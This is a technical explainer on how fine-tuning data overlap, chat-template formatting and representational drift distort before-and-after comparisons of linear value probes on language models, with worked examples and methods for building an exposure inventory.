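# How fine-tuning data and chat formatting distort before-and-after comparisons of value probes

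## What a value probe reads before and after fine-tuning

A value probe is a linear formula that estimates how strongly a language model prefers the outcome or task described in a short text. It computes this estimate, a single number, from the model's internal state while the model processes the text. Here, a model prefers one outcome to another if it picks that outcome more often when a prompt offers both. Researchers use value probes to study these preferences. To check whether further training has changed them, they run the probe on the same texts before and after the training and compare the numbers.

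Comparing a probe's scores before and after fine-tuning can be misleading. The training data may have included the texts being scored, or others on the same topics, and training also changes how a model processes chat formatting and the form of a question. Either effect can change a text's score even if the model still makes all the same choices.

### Activations, fine-tuning and linear probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens and adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. It has 4,096 entries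 in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models that Tsatsos studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). Information flows only forwards through the text, so only the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. The reading position is the token whose activation goes into a probe, or the set of tokens whose activations a researcher averages.

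Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers train it further to act as an assistant, which produces a chat model. A chat model takes its input in a chat template, which consists of fixed text and special tokens that mark where a system instruction, a user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In a before-and-after comparison, the original model is the version before the fine-tuning being studied (usually already a chat model), and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterwards.

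Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only those two. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-64 adapter trains about 520,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used rank-64 adapters to make Llama 3.3 70B speak as a historical figure, with 300 example answers per figure. Despite its small size, an adapter acts on every prompt the model receives afterwards, including prompts unrelated to the 300 examples.

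A linear probe is about the simplest instrument that can read an activation. For a text x with activation h(x) it computes

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of the activation, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. The result s(x) is the probe score. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along it. As Tsatsos points out, movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. In a space of 4,096 dimensions the probe registers one, and whatever happens in the other 4,095 makes no difference to it.

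### From choices to utilities, and from utilities to a probe

A researcher needs target numbers to find w and b, but a model's preferences come as choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) converted choices into numbers for 23 models. They wrote 500 short outcomes ("You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%"), showed a model two of them as options A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, to be answered with one letter. They presented each pair in both orders because some models without a clear preference pick the same letter regardless of the outcome it labels, and averaging over the orders turns those answers into a fifty-fifty split. Covering every pair would have taken 124,750 comparisons, so an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The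 elicitation format is the wording of such a question, the order and labels of its options, any system prompt and the required form of answer.

The choices then go into a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a noisy quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ², as if the language model drew a fresh value for both outcomes at every comparison and picked the larger. If the draws are independent and follow normal distributions, the probability of picking x over y is

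P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best account for the observed choices. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of one half each, the fraction equals 1 and the model should pick the better one 84% of the time; with means 2 apart, about 98%. The mean μ is what people usually call the utility of the outcome. Only differences between means, relative to the noise, enter the formula. One could add 10 to every utility, or double all the means and standard deviations, without altering a single predicted choice. A utility of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and 1.5 in one model is not the same amount of anything as 1.5 in another.

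Assigning one number to each outcome is also a simplification. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several latent orderings predict models' choices among jokes, moral dilemmas and factual quantities better than a single ordering does. Most value probes still aim at a single utility scale.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities can be read from the model's activations. They gave the model one outcome at a time, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes on them to output a mean and a variance for that outcome's utility. They fitted the probes to the same pairwise choices as before, so that the outputs for individual outcomes would explain the choices between pairs. On held-out comparisons, the probes' accuracy rose with model size and approached that of utilities fitted without using activations.

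In the closest successor to that work, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) split the procedure into two steps. They first had models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a utility for each task. They then used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict the utilities from activations, usually taken at the special token that closes the user's turn. On tasks outside the training set, the probe scores correlated with utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of the regression entirely, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A similar regression did worse on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about but not how much Gemma or Qwen favours it, so the probes pick up something beyond subject matter.

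The probes also pick up features other than value, because the regression gives some weight to any feature that correlates with utility in the fitting data. Gilg and colleagues showed this by removing the probe's direction from Gemma's activations and fitting a second probe on what remained. The second probe predicted utilities almost as well within the same mix of tasks but failed on new topics, because it relied on topic-specific cues.

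The probe's score is also only loosely related to the model's choices. Pushing activations along the probe's direction switched Gemma's choices almost completely from one task to the other but barely affected Qwen's. Deleting the direction left Gemma's choice unchanged on 98 to 99% of task pairs. The score can therefore presumably change with little effect on behaviour.

### Frozen and refitted probes

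A researcher who has a probe for the original model can either freeze it, applying the same w and b to the fine-tuned model's activations, or refit it on the fine-tuned model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits belief probes on an unmodified model and then uses them, frozen, to score fine-tuned versions of that model on subjects that include animal welfare, under several system prompts. Refitting requires new activations and, for a value probe, newly elicited choices and newly fitted utilities. Sturgeon and colleagues, who study truth rather than value, retrained their probe on each fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false statements.

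The frozen probe makes the problem easiest to state. Write h₀ for activations in the original model and h₁ for activations in the fine-tuned model, and let a prompt consist of a content x (the outcome) in a format f (the template, the system prompt, the phrasing around the outcome). The constant b cancels, and the change in score is

s₁(x,f) − s₀(x,f) = w · [h₁(x,f) − h₀(x,f)]

This one number is all that the probe delivers for one prompt, and at least four things can contribute to it:

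change in score = changed values + effect of having trained on x + effect of format f + general drift

The researcher wants to detect changes in the model's values. If fine-tuning makes the model favour an outcome more, and it still represents favour along w, the outcome's score goes up.

The next term comes from exposure, which is how closely a probe prompt matches something in the fine-tuning data, from a verbatim copy down to a shared topic. Models carry a trace of what they have trained on. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained linear probes to tell texts that had been in a model's training data from texts that had not. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it, with 0.5 as pure guessing. The AUC reached 0.78 for pretraining data but only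 about 0.54 to 0.61 for data from later training stages. The later-stage trace is therefore weak even for probes trained to detect it, and a value probe picks it up only as far as w overlaps with it. But a modest average bias across the trained prompts is enough to shift their mean score, even if it is too small to classify single texts.

The format term is less intuitive because both models receive the same f, but they have different histories with it. Fine-tuning data usually come in one template and one style of question. The fine-tuned model has learned what tends to follow, so its activations in that format can shift for reasons unrelated to the outcome placed inside the template. The same outcome in a plain sentence might show a different change, or none. Probe scores respond strongly to formatting even within a single model. Sturgeon and colleagues note that chat formatting shifts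 the absolute level of their scores, so they report contrasts between statements instead of raw values. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe fitted under one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under that prompt, on a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, and between 0.16 and 0.73 after the prompt was tuned. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly, so a drop in a probe's performance is little evidence of what caused it.

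General drift is the change in activations that fine-tuning causes on many prompts, including ones unrelated to the values it targets. Its size varies widely with the kind of training. Tsatsos compared the activations of a base model and a further-trained version on the same prompt, using the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96 after fine-tuning on long reasoning texts written by a stronger model, and 0.9998 or higher after reinforcement learning alone. Large drift will nearly always have some component along w, whatever w represents.

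A single reading gives one equation with four unknowns. A rise of 1 might come entirely from a change in value, or it might combine a rise of 1.5 from exposure and format with a fall of 0.5 in value, in which case the researcher would get even the sign wrong. Adding the terms is also a simplification, because they can interact. For example, exposure may matter more in the trained format than outside it. Measuring each term requires further readings for comparison. Held-out prompts, whose item, wording or topic was kept out of the fine-tuning data, help measure the effect of exposure, and other formats help measure the effect of format. A control fine-tune, a model trained on the same prompts and in the same format but without the intended change in preferences, should show the three unwanted terms without the change in value. Dai and colleagues apply this logic to exposure by subtracting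 the average change on untrained items from the average change on trained ones, a difference of differences.

### Two models with the same preferences and different scores

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first records how much the model favours an outcome, and the second records how familiar the text is. Only the first affects the model's choices. In the data used to fit the probe, favoured outcomes happen to be described in more familiar wording, so the regression gives both entries equal weight, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. Fine-tuning then exposes the model to a lot of text about kayaks without changing its choices.

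| Outcome | Activation, original model | Score | Activation, fine-tuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty declines | (3, 2) | 5 | (3, 2) | 5 |
| You receive a kayak | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 5) | 6 |

The model chooses the decline in poverty by the same margin before and after fine-tuning. But the frozen probe ranks the kayak last before fine-tuning and first after it, so a researcher who saw only the probe's scores would report an alarming change in values.

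Chat formatting causes a different error. Suppose the second entry registers the trained chat template instead of familiarity, and fine-tuning adds 3 to that entry for every prompt inside the template. The scores become 8 and 5. They keep the same order this time, but the fine-tuned model appears to value everything more than it did before.

### Why refitting does not remove the problem

Refitting the probe would fix the kayak example. The fine-tuned model's choices have not changed, so its utilities have not either, and a new regression over many outcomes would shift weight from familiarity, which no longer predicts utility, to the entry that does. In a real experiment, however, exposure and utility are often correlated, because fine-tuning is usually meant to raise or lower the model's preference for the outcomes it trains on. The regression then uses exposure to predict utility, and the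 probe will look accurate on any test set with the same correlation.

Format affects the probe's reading in the same way if the trained outcomes share a layout that the others lack. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, documents this effect for a different concept. She trained a probe to separate test questions from ordinary requests, using benchmark items as the tests and casual chat as the requests. When she rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark layout, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on data in which layout and purpose varied independently mislabelled 7.2%.

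A refitted probe is trained to predict the fine-tuned model's utilities, which summarize its answers to a particular kind of question. If the fine-tuning data included such questions, as in Mazeika and colleagues' method for changing utilities, the new utilities may describe little more than how the model has learned to answer them. The probe can predict these utilities very well without showing whether the model's preferences have changed outside the questionnaire.

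Two refitted scores also differ for reasons that two frozen scores do not. With w₀, b₀ for the original probe and w₁, b₁ for the new one, the change in score works out as

s₁ − s₀ = w₀ · (h₁ − h₀) + (w₁ − w₀) · h₁ + (b₁ − b₀)

The first term is the frozen comparison, with its four possible ingredients. The rest comes from the change of probe. Part of that change is in units, because utilities have no natural zero or scale. Sturgeon and colleagues handle the equivalent problem for truth by rescaling each probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. The direction w₁ is harder to determine, since it depends on the prompts used to find it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped identical task texts in different framings of the same concept and computed a direction from each. Directions computed from different halves of the tasks under the same framing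 had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had a cosine of 0.37.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which scores truth probes under 15 wordings of an instruction, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on the validation data, but on the same further trials the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080, which is almost perfectly backwards, and the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986. The paper still does not call the frozen direction the better measurement in general, and it is right not to, because frozen probes also have a weakness.

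### When the direction itself moves

Fine-tuning can also change which direction encodes value, a separate problem from the additions to the score along a fixed direction discussed so far. Careful choice of inputs does not prevent it. Even if the prompts are new to both models and the format is neutral, the frozen probe still measures the direction that encoded value before fine-tuning. In the invented example, suppose the fine-tuned model stores its preferences in a third entry, to which the old probe gives no weight. The probe would no longer separate poverty from kayak, even though the model's choices had not changed.

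Fine-tuning is more likely to rotate a value direction partway than completely. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.58 between truth directions before and after training that induced emergent misalignment, a condition in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious. Training the model to speak as a historical figure rotated the direction far less. If a value direction rotated as much as the truth direction did in the misaligned model, the probe lay exactly along the old direction, and the model represented value as strongly as before, the gaps between the probe's scores for different outcomes would shrink to about 58% of their former size. The model's preferences would then look weaker even though they hadn't changed. Real probes can do better than this calculation suggests. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees with hardly any loss of AUC. The angle between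 two probes' weight vectors is also an unreliable guide to how well one probe will work in place of the other. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes for different personas of one model and found an average cosine of only 0.09 between them, yet each probe predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity of the personas' utilities would explain.

A moved direction and a changed format can also occur together. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist and applied the original model's probe to it. Its scores correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, compared with 0.71 for a probe fitted on the sadist. They read this as a sign that fine-tuning had installed a partly distinct preference structure. That may well be right, but the format changed along with the weights, because they recorded the sadist's activations under a prompt describing the sadistic persona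 and the original model's without one.

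## Finding which probe prompts the fine-tuning data already covers

Exposure is the only one of the four contributions to a change in score that a researcher can examine before running either model. The researcher compares each probe prompt with the fine-tuning data and records the closest match in an inventory.

### Levels of exposure

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain one question in the format used by Mazeika and colleagues, where option A is "You receive a kayak" and option B is "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Other prompts can overlap with this question in several ways.

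| Level of exposure | Example of a probe prompt |
|---|---|
| Verbatim prompt | The same question, with the same outcomes in the same order |
| Same item in a new pair | The kayak against "You receive a horse" |
| Paraphrase | "Someone gives you a kayak" |
| Same topic | "You spend a weekend canoeing" |
| Same question frame, new content | The same question wording, with two outcomes about interest rates |

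Content overlap shrinks from a verbatim prompt to one that shares only a topic. A shared frame does not fit on that scale, because frame and content can vary separately. A bare outcome such as "You receive a kayak", the kind of text that Mazeika and colleagues' probes are run on, overlaps fully with the training question in content but not at all in frame. The question about interest rates shares the training question's frame but none of its content. The inventory therefore needs two entries per prompt, one for content and one for frame.

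A prompt on a new subject is a doubtful example of an unexposed prompt if it asks for the same thing in the same way as the fine-tuning data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations at a time and tested it on all twelve. Harmful behaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. The evidence is indirect, because they measured answers rather than probe scores and a task is a looser category than a fixed question wording.

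### The overlap in the utility-control experiment

Mazeika and colleagues' attempt to change a model's utilities shows how completely fine-tuning data can overlap with probe prompts. They tried to replace the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model answered each question in the role of six people, with profiles drawn from US census data. The dataset had 373 outcomes and 12,746 questions, each comparing two outcomes. They trained the model on 10,196 questions for two epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other 2,550. On the test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

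The paper describes an 80–20 split of the questions. It does not describe a split of the outcomes, and that makes a large difference. Since each question mentions two outcomes, the average outcome appears in

2 × 12,746 / 373 ≈ 68 questions,

of which 2 × 10,196 / 373 ≈ 55 are in the training set. Over two epochs, the model processes the average outcome about 109 times. If the split was random, an outcome with only ten questions would have about one chance in ten million of missing the training set altogether (0.2 to the power of 10). For an outcome with 68 questions the chance is about 3 in 10⁴⁸. So practically none of the 373 outcomes is new to the fine-tuned model.

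The test accuracy therefore shows that the training transfers to new pairs of trained outcomes. This is a real result because the 373 outcomes form 69,378 possible pairs, and the training questions cover at most 15% of them. But a model could achieve it by learning a single utility for each outcome. Fitting 373 utilities to 10,196 comparisons would predict most of the remaining comparisons too, and would not help predict choices about outcomes that aren't on the list. Mazeika and colleagues also report a visible reduction in political bias, which they take as evidence of significant generalization. That evidence is weaker the more closely the policy proposals used to measure bias resemble the trained outcomes.

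A value probe that takes these outcomes one at a time runs only on text the model was fine-tuned on. Splitting the outcomes into fitting and test sets for the probe doesn't help, because the test outcomes are kept out of the regression but were still in the fine-tuning data.

The training loss determines what kind of exposure this is. For a question q, let p be the share of the six simulated citizens who prefer option A. The loss on that question is

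L(q) = −p log P(A | q) − (1 − p) log P(B | q)

where P(A | q) is the probability that the model gives to the letter A as its answer. If four citizens out of six choose A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third. The only tokens that the model learns to predict are the two letters. It never trains on producing the words "You receive a kayak", although it processes them in dozens of questions.

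Another term in the loss penalizes changes in the model's activations (its hidden states). For each text in a second dataset, it adds up the squared distances between the new and old activations over all layers. This gives a before-and-after comparison little protection, because the second dataset, Magpie-Pro-300k, consists of general instructions, not preference questions. The penalty keeps activations close to their old values on ordinary requests but leaves them much freer to change on the 373 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues froze the final matrix that turns activations into token probabilities, so the model can only change its answers by changing its activations.

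### How training on a text changes its activations

A single training step shows why exposure comes in degrees. Take a layer that multiplies an incoming vector a by a weight matrix W. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which is the direction in which the output would have to move to increase the loss fastest. Gradient descent with step size η then changes W by −η g aᵀ. If another text later produces the incoming vector a′ at the same layer, its output changes by

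ΔW a′ = −η g (a · a′)

The direction of the change is the same for every text, and its size depends on how similar a′ is to a. The layer's output changes a lot for the trained text, somewhat less for a paraphrase, which produces similar vectors, and for an unrelated text only as far as its vectors overlap with the trained ones. If that output goes straight into the activation that the probe reads, the probe score changes by −η (w · g)(a · a′). This is only a sketch, because real fine-tuning takes many steps and alters many layers at once. But it also applies to the shared frame, since identical question wording produces similar vectors whatever the outcomes are.

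Several groups have looked for this trace, mostly to find out whether an attacker could identify a model's training data. *LUMIA* (2024), an early example, applies linear probes to internal states. Dai and colleagues used probes on released models and found only a weak trace of later-stage training data. They also fine-tuned a model on maths problems they had chosen, then computed the direction from the average activation on untrained problems to the average on trained ones. This direction was very stable, with a mean cosine of 0.96 between versions computed from different resamples of the problems. But in a related test, a probe for classifying single problems as trained or untrained did no better on the fine-tuned model than on the original. A trace can therefore be consistent across a group of problems but too weak to show whether any one of them was in the training data.

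Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A router selects the subnetworks using a linear projection of the activation. Before fine-tuning, a classifier given this projection could not distinguish examples that would be in the training set from others. After two epochs it did so with an AUC of 0.661, even with the router's weights frozen, so the information must have been in the activations. A random projection of the same rank reached 0.594. This second result matters most for value probes, because it means that directions chosen without regard to the training data still carry some information about which examples were in it. However, a value probe has only one direction, while the classifier could combine many.

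### Searching the fine-tuning data

The standard search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a current version used to remove benchmark questions from training data. The developers index every run of eight tokens in the benchmark items and look for the same runs in each training document. They extend each match token by token, then score the overlap, giving rare runs more weight than common ones. According to the report, the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

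Preference questions cause two more problems for this method. Most tokenizers will split "You receive a kayak" into fewer than eight tokens, so a search for eight-token runs cannot find it. The search also produces false matches, because all of Mazeika and colleagues' questions begin with the same sentences and therefore match each other whatever their outcomes. It is better to separate this shared frame from the outcomes before searching, then look for each outcome as a complete string, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

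Literal searches still miss nearly all paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the programming problems in the CodeForces test set and for every problem in another set, MBPP. They then applied the filters from several model releases to these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Programming problems leave more room for rewording than a four-word outcome does, so a search for outcomes might miss fewer paraphrases, but it would still miss one like "Someone gives you a kayak".

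Embedding search can find such matches. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors with a high cosine similarity. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, adds this step because its first filter catches near-duplicates but not paraphrases. It removes any training claim with a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more to a held-out claim. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) instead retains candidates between 0.75 and 0.95 and leaves closer ones to exact matching. Such thresholds don't carry over between embedding models, because each model produces a different distribution of similarities.

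A high cosine doesn't prove duplication either. Only 60 to 85% of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled with cosines above 0.8 were real duplicates. They therefore had a language model judge the closest matches, and checked its judgments against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model recognized at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the others. It was worse at recognizing looser matches, where one task contains the other, and missed 30% of those for CodeForces. A researcher with a few hundred outcomes can have a model judge the ten nearest training items for each one, then check the doubtful cases by hand.

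Value probes can have similar wording but very different values. Mazeika and colleagues' list, for example, includes both "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000". An embedding search will probably place these close together, while a judge should mark them as not equivalent. Both results would be correct, because the model presumably prefers the larger sum by a wide margin, but the two texts produce similar vectors at most layers. Training on one is therefore likely to move the activations of the other. The inventory should record such pairs as near matches with different values, not merely as an overlap in topic.

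Fine-tuning may affect even outcomes that have no duplicate in the training data, if they come from the same list as the trained ones. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates left accuracy between 65% and 69%, so they conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gain. MuSR is a weak test of that conclusion, because the most similar texts in the corpus had cosine similarities of only about 0.4. On MBPP, which had closer matches, training on similar texts raised accuracy by 2.4 points, while training on semantic duplicates raised it by 7.2 points on problems without duplicates. The difference between those gains could be due to chance, because each accuracy had a standard error of about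 3.4 points. The evidence that sharing a question type with the training data affects results is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing a topic does not.

### Measuring exposure from the two models

Text searches measure how close a prompt is to the data, not how much the model learned from the match. The gain in log-probability measures the latter. For a text x with n tokens, let P₀ be the probabilities from the original model and P₁ those from the fine-tuned model. The average gain per token is

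gain(x) = (1/n) Σₜ [log P₁(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log P₀(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

If fine-tuning raises the probability of every token from 0.10 to 0.15, the gain is log 1.5, or about 0.41. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested attacks of this kind on models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters and found that using the original model as a reference consistently made trained examples easier to recognize. For Llama-2, the AUC reached 0.72 to 0.78 on three datasets. This approach also takes little compute. The method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) builds on the same probability differences and needs one pass through each model per text, while some earlier methods needed about 42 or 101 passes.

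The gain on a prompt's own words can miss exposure, though, because fine-tuning often trains only on the answers. In the utility-control experiment, the model is never trained to predict the words that describe an outcome. The probabilities of those words may hardly change even if the model has processed them a hundred times, so a researcher who looked only at those probabilities could classify the most heavily trained outcomes as unexposed. The gain therefore also needs to be computed on the answer tokens, given the question.

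Computing it on the more popular answer alone can give the wrong sign. Suppose four of the six citizens prefer A, and the original model gives A a probability of 0.95. Successful training lowers this to 0.67 and raises B from 0.05 to 0.33. The gain on A is then −0.35, as if the model had unlearned the question. The right measure weights both letters by their targets:

p [log P₁(A) − log P₀(A)] + (1 − p) [log P₁(B) − log P₀(B)]

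This comes to (2/3)(−0.35) + (1/3)(1.90) ≈ 0.40, which equals the drop in training loss on that question. A bare outcome has no answer of its own, but one can average this quantity over the training questions that include the outcome.

If fine-tuning has really changed the model's preferences, its agreement with the assembly will improve even on questions it never trained on. A gain on a probe question is therefore a sign of exposure only if it exceeds the gain on comparable untrained questions.

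Reinforcement learning may not leave this sign. Dai and colleagues trained the same model on the same maths problems in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, the AUC for recognizing trained problems from the model's loss rose from 0.49 to 0.66 after one epoch and 0.91 after two. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, it stayed at 0.49. Yet after reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the trained problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the untrained ones. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence against exposure if the fine-tuning used rewards.

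*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that uses the activations of models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers blanked out the key information in a question and measured how far the activations moved, relative to the movement when they did the same to similar questions. Activations moved further for trained questions and varied less across paraphrases. A score combining these measures reached an AUC of 0.80 on one model. But the trained questions came from each model's training set and the untrained ones from a single 2026 maths contest, so the score may partly reflect differences between the two sources. Comparing each question with similar ones reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

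### Plotting score change against exposure

With the inventory complete, a researcher can plot the change in probe score for each prompt against its exposure, marking prompts in the trained frame separately. If exposure is a number E(x), such as the gain, a straight line gives a first summary:

s₁(x) − s₀(x) = α + β E(x) + error

The slope β estimates how much the score changes per unit of exposure, and α estimates the change on a prompt with none.

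The plot needs two versions because fine-tuning usually raises some preferences and lowers others, and these changes cancel out when averaged over all outcomes. The second version therefore reverses the sign of the change for outcomes that the training was supposed to make less attractive, so that every intended change counts as positive. The unreversed version is still necessary because, if the probe responds to familiarity, all trained outcomes move in the same direction, and reversing half the signs would hide that shift.

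Suppose that, in the version with reversed signs, scores rise by 1.2 on trained outcomes, 0.9 on paraphrases and 0.1 on outcomes with no counterpart in the data. Most of the rise then depends on exposure. Training may have left a trace that the probe detects, or it may really have changed the model's preferences, but only about the outcomes in the training set. Neither the plot nor the difference of differences that Dai and colleagues use can distinguish these explanations, because subtracting the change on untrained items leaves both effects in place. If scores instead rose by 1.0 at every level, including outcomes with no counterpart, exposure to content could not explain the rise, but a shared frame or general drift still could.

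The plot would be nearly useless for the utility-control data because all 373 outcomes have the same level of content exposure. The number of training questions per outcome may vary around 55, but with no outcomes near zero, α could only be estimated by extrapolation. Keeping 75 randomly chosen outcomes out of training would have supplied points near zero. It would have left about 8,100 of the 12,746 questions to train on, compared with the 10,196 that Mazeika and colleagues used.

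### When the fine-tuning data are not available

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. The gain on a prompt's own words can still be measured, because it requires only the two models. Measuring the gain on answers also requires guessing the question format and the target answers.

A researcher can also get the fine-tuned model to produce text resembling its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted an Olmo 2 model a million times with only the opening of its chat template. The resulting text was closer to the model's post-training data than text generated without the template, probably because the template appears only in that stage of training. The researcher can then search the generated text for the probe's outcomes, preferably by comparing embeddings, since the same paper found that string matching agrees poorly with similarity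 in meaning. Generating text from the original model in the same way shows which topics and question frames are new. A match is good evidence of exposure, but the lack of one means little because the model may not reproduce every outcome it trained on.

Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the real training data. The attacker fine-tunes copies of the original model on similar data, holding some examples back, and compares how the copies respond to trained and held-out examples. Even one copy improved detection of training examples in the real target model. For value probes, such a copy would show roughly how much exposure alone can change the score, provided the substitute data resemble the real data in format and amount.

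A developer's assurance that it has filtered the data is weaker evidence than any of these checks. The Olmo team filtered its data, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test set, word for word, in the reinforcement learning data. The team has since corrected this. If the training data remain unknown, it is safest to list any published outcome in the inventory as "possibly exposed", and the comparison has to rely on prompts written after the fine-tuning.

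## Choosing the chat format and the token at which both models are read

A value probe's score for an outcome depends on the exact string around the outcome and on the token at which the model is read, so both must be the same for the two models being compared. This is easy to get wrong because software builds the string automatically and usually gives no warning when the two strings differ.

### One outcome inside a chat template

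The table below shows how a Qwen chat template wraps the outcome "You receive a kayak". The system text comes from a Qwen prompt in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). The tokens after the outcome follow the sequence that *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives for Qwen3-4B.

| Row | Token or text | Function |
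|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-turn marker, "system", newline | Opens the system turn |
| 2 | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | System text |
| 3 | End-of-turn marker, newline | Closes the system turn |
| 4 | Start-of-turn marker, "user", newline | Opens the user's turn |
| 5 | "You receive a kayak" | Content |
| 6 | End-of-turn marker | Closes the user's turn |
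| 7 | Newline | Separates the turns |
| 8 | Start-of-turn marker | Opens the assistant's turn |
| 9 | "assistant" | Role marker |
| 10 | Newline | Last token before the answer |

The first four rows come before the outcome, so their activations are the same whatever the outcome is. A probe can distinguish outcomes only from row 5 onwards.

The template is a short program stored with the model's tokenizer, and a fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved set of weights) normally comes with its own copy. If that copy differs from the original model's, the same code produces different strings for the two models. For example, when the researcher supplies no system text, one copy may insert a default while the other leaves out the system turn. Templates for reasoning models can also add thinking tags, which mark off the model's working, after the role marker. If a template already includes a start-of-text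 token, a tokenizer that adds one by default will produce two.

Such differences also change the position of the token to be read. In the table, the end-of-turn marker after the outcome is the fifth token from the end. Without rows 8 to 10, which many programs add only on request, it is the second from the end. Code that always takes the fifth token from the end would then read a token inside the outcome and still return a plausible number. Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose a version of Qwen3-4B that never produces a thinking block, partly because such a block would shift token positions.

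Chat templates also differ between model families in which turns they include. Gemma's template labels the assistant "model" and has no system turn, so Gilg and colleagues put persona instructions at the start of the user's message. A "system prompt" in Gemma is therefore a different kind of input from one in Qwen, even if the words are identical.

### Comparing a base model with a chat model

No format is neutral between a base model and a chat model. The turn markers may have appeared rarely or never in the base model's training text. A language model looks up a learned vector for each token, and pretraining gives a marker a useful vector only if the marker occurs in that text. A poorly trained vector does little harm by itself, since it is the same for every prompt and the probe's constant can largely absorb it. The bigger problem is that the information attention collects from earlier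 tokens depends on the current token, and a base model has had no reason to learn to summarize the user's message at an unfamiliar marker. If a probe does badly at the marker, the base model may still represent the relevant information at other tokens.

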